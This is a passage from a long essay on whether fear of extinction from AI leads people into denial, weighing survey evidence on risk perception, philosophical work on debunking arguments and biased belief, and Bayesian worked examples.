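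This is the most direct evidence on whether warnings about AI backfire, and it goes against the denial claim. The alarming headlines raised concern, whereas they should have lowered it or left it unchanged if the thought of catastrophe generally drove people into denial. The size of the study makes a chance result unlikely. But reading a few headlines in a survey is a mild experience, and people unmoved by a headline might still recoil from a long, vivid account of how their own children could die. The headlines also gave people reasons both to believe in the risk and to fear it, so fear may not have caused the increase in concern. Some readers may also have reacted defensively but been outweighed in the average by a larger number who became more concerned.

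Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on six themes with 1,063 respondents to find out which would do most to mobilise people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This result is not evidence that respondents refused to believe the messages about extinction, though readers could take it that way because the researchers explain the failure of those messages partly by people's avoidance of death.

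People may respond weakly to a message about extinction even if they believe it. Someone who already thinks AI might kill everyone will learn little from being told so. Another person may accept the message but see nothing useful to do about it, whereas a parent who reads that chatbots harm children can take away a phone or complain to a school. The voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher would presumably have responded weakly to such a message. To find out whether fear produced disbelief, the researchers would have had to measure how frightened each message made people and what probability they gave to extinction before and after reading it.

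The test is still useful to campaigners, who need to know what moves people to act. Together with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, it suggests that warnings of extinction can raise concern about catastrophe but be a poor way to recruit supporters.

### How people rate AI on scales of risk

A few researchers have applied the methods of the psychometric paradigm to AI. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic experts on AI. Both groups rated 71 scenarios about what AI might do in areas such as health care, art, jobs and warfare. They judged how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

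The experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did. They also saw less risk in them and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments. This resembles the old disagreement over nuclear power. Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes, with experts more worried than the public. But most of the 71 scenarios were about ordinary uses of AI, and an expert could be relaxed about AI in hospitals and still very worried about extinction.

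The public saw more risk than the experts did but thought the scenarios less likely. This is not necessarily denial, because the public was less inclined to expect the welcome developments as well as the alarming ones. Lay people may have known less about how quickly AI was improving.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a related paper by the same team, offers a better test. In it, 1,100 people in Germany rated the same 71 scenarios. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96% of the variation in how good or bad the scenarios seemed, while judged likelihood had no significant relation to how good or bad they seemed. People did not generally think the scenarios they disliked were less likely, as they would if wishful thinking were widespread, or more likely, as they would if bad feelings raised their estimates.

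But these results come from comparing the average ratings of scenarios, so they could hide opposite reactions in different people, just as the early work on dread could.

The experts' ratings are no easier to interpret. Experts may see less risk because they understand the systems better, because they like AI and have chosen to work on it, or because of the threat to their self-image that Bengio describes.

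## Whether the dread evidence defeats the denial claim, premise by premise

Written out in full, the denial claim is an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. The thought of extinction from AI frightens people.
2. People tend to disbelieve frightening propositions because they are frightening.
3. This tendency explains why actual sceptics think extinction from AI is improbable.
4. Fear is insensitive to the truth, so it would produce the same disbelief even if AI were going to kill everyone.
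5. Therefore, the sceptics' disbelief deserves less weight.

The objection from risk research is shorter.

1. People rate dreaded hazards as riskier than other hazards.
2. People dread extinction from AI.
3. Therefore, fear should make people more likely to believe in extinction from AI.

Even if the objection succeeds, it contradicts only one premise of the denial claim, that people tend to disbelieve frightening propositions. It doesn't address whether fear is a bad basis for a belief. The objection and the denial claim also both assume that people are frightened of extinction from AI, so anyone who thinks, like Wiggins, that most people feel little about the prospect should reject both.

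The objection has three gaps. A hazard can score high on the dread factor without people feeling dread, people can rate a risk as high without thinking it probable, and a pattern across hazards may not hold across people. Experiments on affect fill some of these gaps. Johnson and Tversky, for example, found that people gave higher estimates of deaths after reading a sad story. The objection is therefore strongest when it relies mainly on such experiments and uses the ratings as supporting evidence.

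### Whether extinction frightens people

Extinction is about as dreadful as anything could be, and some people find the thought of it hard to bear. But a person can agree that an outcome would be terrible without feeling afraid of it. Americans told pollsters they were more concerned about deepfakes than about human extinction, and during the Cold War most people seldom thought about nuclear war even though they expected it to kill them.

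A defender of the denial claim can reply that fear works before people notice it, and that they sense where a thought is leading and turn away in time to stay calm. A sceptic's report that she feels no fear doesn't rule this out. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, reviews research showing that people generally cannot detect their own biases by introspection, because a biased judgment feels the same as an unbiased one.

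However, the reply makes the premise hard to test unless sceptics show some sign of hidden fear besides their scepticism, such as changing the subject or becoming angry when extinction comes up. The people who told Meindertsma they would rather not go into it do show such a sign, but it is missing in sceptics who are happy to argue about extinction at length.

### How strong a tendency the denial claim needs

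The dread evidence defeats the premise that people tend to disbelieve frightening propositions if it means that fear always, or nearly always, produces disbelief. The League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first for risk, and opponents of nuclear power both feared a serious accident and thought one likely. Bengio is a counterexample from AI. He wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", but he kept worrying.

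A more modest version of the claim is that fear produces disbelief when people can do nothing about the threat. Meindertsma's remarks about powerlessness suggest this, and Witte's model of fear appeals predicts something similar. In 2013, people rated nuclear power the least controllable of the 30 hazards and still gave it the second-highest risk score, which seems to count against this version too. But they were rating whether personal skill or care could prevent death, and people who cannot stop a meltdown can still vote, protest or move away. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, were also probably more confident than most that citizens can change things, so denial caused by helplessness may have been unusually hard to find among them.

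Nuclear war is a better test, because most people thought they could do nothing to prevent it. Many of them still thought it quite likely, so helplessness and fear do not generally lead people to disbelieve in a danger. They may do so in some people, since the participants in Amsterdam who showed wishful thinking about electric shocks also had no way to avoid them.

The denial claim can also be about one person, as when someone says that a particular colleague dismisses the risk out of fear. The dread evidence is weak evidence against this version when the person has revealed their own motives. Ivanov's mother, for example, told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong, and her remark is better evidence about her than any survey average. But often the only grounds for the claim are that extinction is frightening and that the colleague does not believe in it. The claim then depends entirely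 on a general tendency for fear to produce disbelief, so evidence against that tendency is also evidence against the claim.

### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the dread findings should change someone's mind. Suppose that Tom gives a probability of 0.5 to the version about helplessness. He thinks researchers would have had a 0.6 chance of getting the dread findings if it were true, because most of the hazards they studied leave people something to do. If it were false, he thinks the chance would have been 0.9. His new probability is:

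(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

Out of 100 cases like this one, the claim would be true in 50, and the findings would turn up in 30 of those. The claim would be false in the other 50, and the findings would turn up in 45 of those. So the claim would be true in 30 of the 75 cases where the findings turn up.

The probabilities are invented, but changing them shows how the result depends on them. Throughout the table, the findings have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is false, while the claim and its starting probability vary.

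| Version of the claim | Probability of the findings if it is true | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear always produces disbelief | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Fear produces disbelief when nothing can be done | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Fear produced disbelief in this person | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The findings nearly refute the claim that fear always produces disbelief, unless someone was very confident of it beforehand. They barely change the probability of the claim about one person. Even before the findings, the claim that fear always produces disbelief should normally get a lower probability than the claim that fear does so when nothing can be done. It cannot be more probable, because it implies the narrower claim.

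Tom would be wrong to apply the rule again for every study that found the same pattern. Ten repetitions would reduce his 0.5 to less than 0.02, but the studies are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Most of them used the same scales and analysed the ratings in the same way, so whatever made the first one misleading probably affected the others too.

He should also count the shock experiments, which are evidence on the other side. If he thinks their results are twice as probable if the claim about helplessness is true than if it is false, his 0.4 rises to about 0.57, slightly above where he began. Someone who trusts the dread research more, or gives less weight to a small bias in judging striped patches, would end up below 0.5. Reasonable people could end up on either side, and none should be very confident.

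### Whether fear explains actual scepticism

Even if fear sometimes produces disbelief, that doesn't show that it explains the views of actual sceptics. Ballantyne sets out what showing this would take, using an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a contest for young musicians, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. It seems reasonable to discount his opinion. But if you learn that he is also a professional judge specially trained to avoid favouritism, his being the father is no longer enough reason to discount it.

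According to Ballantyne, you can discount an opinion as biased only if you have reason to think that something tends to bias judgments of that kind and that it applies to the person who holds the opinion. You must also have looked properly for anything that might offset the bias, and know of nothing that does.

Priya, an invented software engineer, has read the case for extinction from AI and thinks extinction very unlikely. To discount her opinion, someone would need evidence that fear biases people towards disbelief in such cases. Everyone knows which way a father is biased when he judges his own child, but experiments on fear and bad moods have found biases towards both belief and disbelief. They would also need evidence that Priya is afraid, and would have to consider whether her training or her habit of checking her own reasoning corrects for the bias. People who disagree with her are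 unlikely to look very hard for evidence that it does.

PauseAI advises its supporters to be empathetic when they notice someone using denial as a coping mechanism, because the person is neither stupid nor doing it on purpose. But denial is hard to recognize reliably in other people. Ballantyne describes a "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in other people much more than in oneself. In one study, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with him did. People who are sure that extinction is a real danger may similarly be too quick to see denial in anyone who doubts it.

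Someone who thinks extinction is likely also shouldn't conclude that only bias could explain why Priya, who knows the arguments, disagrees. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knows more. He accepts something like it for members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen photographs of the Earth from space, but the evidence about what future AI systems will do is much less conclusive.

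The blind spot should also worry Priya. Ballantyne compares biased people to a pilot at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Once she knows she is flying that high, feeling clear-headed shouldn't reassure her, and she needs an oxygen detector. Similarly, if Priya had good reason to think that fear was distorting her judgment, looking inward and feeling fine wouldn't help.

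Even when a person says he was in denial, fear of extinction may not be the reason. Bengio's early lack of concern is probably the best-documented case. He mentions the weakness of AI at the time, the threat to his self-image, and that he "was not paying enough attention" to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI, which is inattention rather than disbelief. Fear of everyone dying may have added little to these factors.

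PauseAI also attributes disbelief partly to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with what they already believe. PauseAI presents this as part of the same account as fear, but it does not require fear. People may reject extinction from AI because it is strange, and they might find it just as hard to believe that AI will cure every disease by 2035. Brauner and colleagues found that the public doubts welcome developments as well as alarming ones, which cognitive dissonance explains better than fear does.

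Anyone who diagnoses denial has to rule out these and several other causes. The table lists the main ones, with evidence that would point to each.

| Other cause of scepticism | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Arguments against extinction | The person becomes less sceptical when someone refutes the arguments |
| Inattention | The person has no settled view, and takes the risk seriously once asked to consider it |
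| The strangeness of the idea | The person is equally sceptical of wonderful predictions about AI |
| Liking AI | The person becomes less sceptical after hearing something unpleasant about AI |
| A career in AI | Sceptics who leave the industry often change their minds |
| Trust in politicians or experts | The person's view changes when theirs does |
| Distrust of AI companies | The person accepts the same warning from someone with nothing to sell |

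None of this evidence is decisive. For example, someone may leave an AI company because they have already changed their mind. A person can also have several of these reasons at once. But anyone who has not looked for this evidence has no grounds for choosing fear over the other reasons.

The arguments should come first on the list because they are the only cause that could also show that the sceptic is right. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, tells readers not to expect good information about a technical issue from psychoanalysing the people involved. He adds, "If technical arguments exist, they get priority."

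### What a causal story can do to a belief

If someone establishes that fear caused Priya's scepticism, the implications depend on whether fear is an "off track" process. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) uses this term for a process that does not follow the truth. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much.

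Wishful thinking is a standard example of an off-track process. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who says that a belief produced by such an "epistemically defective" process is unjustified. The premise that fear is insensitive to the truth is therefore plausible when fear alone produces a belief, but it rarely does. In the shock experiment, the threat made people slightly worse at recognising the dangerous pattern, but they still recognised it more than two times in three, so their judgments were biased but still largely followed the truth.

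This matters because Kahane requires the off-track process to leave no room for processes that do track the truth. Otherwise almost any belief could be debunked. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that's true, critics of Marx still have to find flaws in the reasons he gave, because the disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent grounds to believe, or led him to look for good reasons and find them.

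Perhaps the idea of extinction upset Priya so much that she spent a month studying it and found the arguments for expecting it weak. She would then be in a better position to judge the risk than someone who shrugged it off. The debunking argument works only if fear also distorted how she judged those arguments.

Kahane thinks debunking is most powerful where people rely on intuition and have no further reasons. So it is a much stronger objection to a sceptic who dismisses extinction because it sounds absurd than to one who argues that a rogue AI would run into physical limits.

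Philosophers disagree about whether learning the cause of a belief matters in its own right. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject. Roger White (2010), whom Vavova criticises, argued that such discoveries are troubling only because of something else they reveal, such as disagreement among intelligent people. On this view, learning that fear had influenced her would add little to Priya's existing knowledge that well-informed people disagree with her.

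Vavova disagrees, and gives an example that doesn't involve people disagreeing. In an experiment, you read some data on pet therapy and conclude that it helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants read the data in a particular way, and that they can't say which half you were in. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, so you should become less confident. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy works, so you must have been in the half that wasn't manipulated.

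Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. The mere possibility of a mistake is not enough, since anyone might be a brain in a vat. Priya would therefore have a reason to change her mind if someone showed her that fear has distorted the views of half the people in her position, but not if they only told her that she might be in denial.

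How far she should change it depends on how likely the influence is and how strong. Suppose that Priya gives extinction a probability of 1%, and learns that there is a 50% chance that fear has halved her estimate. Without fear, she would then have said 2%. A simple correction is to average the two possibilities:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.5%

A 30% chance that fear has influenced her would give 1.3%, and a 70% chance would give 1.7%. In all three cases, she would still think extinction very improbable. Her estimate would change much more if fear could have reduced it tenfold. A 50% chance of that would raise it to 5.5%. Showing how large a bias is therefore matters much more than showing that it exists, but the people who make the denial claim never try to show how large it is.

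Priya also has to know the direction of the bias because, as Vavova points out, people generally cannot correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. If Priya discovers that she is afraid of extinction and then reads the literature on dread, she might conclude that fear has inflated her 1% estimate and that she should lower it. Fear is a reason to raise a sceptic's estimate only if it has lowered that estimate, so the dread evidence weakens the conclusion of the denial claim as well as its premise about frightening propositions.

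In many cases, the sensible response is to think again. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about such an influence worries people but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that it can still give them a practical reason to investigate further. Priya could reread the arguments she found weakest, or ask someone who is not frightened to check her reasoning.

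### The reverse charge against people who believe in the danger

Sceptics can reverse the debunking argument and say that dread and vivid films have made people believe in a danger the evidence does not support. Their argument has the same form as the denial claim: extinction from AI is frightening and easy to picture, such things seem likelier than they are, and this explains why people believe in the danger, so their belief deserves less weight.

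Agar and Vilaça make a version of this charge in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025). They take the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, a quality that makes a person seem to have superhuman powers, and apply it to threats. Conservationists already describe some species as charismatic. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think superintelligent AI is a charismatic threat, like the tiger, because of Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. They think climate change is more like the mole-rat.

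Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of cause that might make people worry more about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects most of humanity, is an extrinsic cause of worry about fungi, because no known species of that kind infects mammals. A paper reporting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were a good reason to worry somewhat more about AI, but suspect that part of the increase came from Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

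The experiments on affect support this charge better than they support the denial claim, because bad feelings usually raised people's judgments of risk. But Agar and Vilaça present it as a conjecture and offer no data on what any individual believes or why. They also decline to estimate how probable a hostile superintelligence is, so they cannot show that people worry about it too much. When they remark that a language model is unlikely to find nuclear launch codes on Reddit, they are responding to a film plot that researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not generally rely on.

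They also write about worry rather than belief. They adopt the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about AI leaves less for climate change. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a similar complaint from the journalist Alex Reisner, that Bengio spoke about future deception by AI without mentioning the fake videos that already affect public debate. These claims are about how people divide their attention, and someone can give too much attention to a danger and still be right about its probability. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also count against a fixed pool, at least for different harms from AI, because headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

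It is unclear whether films make extinction seem more likely. According to Fiske, *The Day After* had almost no effect on how likely Americans thought nuclear war was. Skynet may make warnings about AI easier to mistake for fiction.

An extrinsic cause can also improve a belief. Agar and Vilaça allow that a film about climate change might bring people's worry closer to the right level without giving them any evidence. Bengio changed his mind partly because of what ChatGPT could do, which was evidence, and partly because he thought of his grandchild, which was not. But the thought of his grandchild seems to have made him take seriously a possibility he had neglected, as an illness might have drawn Marx's attention to something real. To debunk Bengio's belief, a sceptic would have to show that love for his grandchild distorted how he judged the evidence, just as debunking Priya's would require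 showing that fear distorted how she judged it.

Both charges therefore need evidence about how fear changes individual people's estimates when the arguments stay the same. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same long case for extinction, calming a randomly chosen half of them first, and asking for a probability before and after. If the calmer people finished with higher estimates, fear would have been lowering belief, and if they finished with lower ones, fear would have been raising it. The averages might also be equal because fear raises some people's estimates and lowers other people's, in which case the calmer group's estimates should be closer together.
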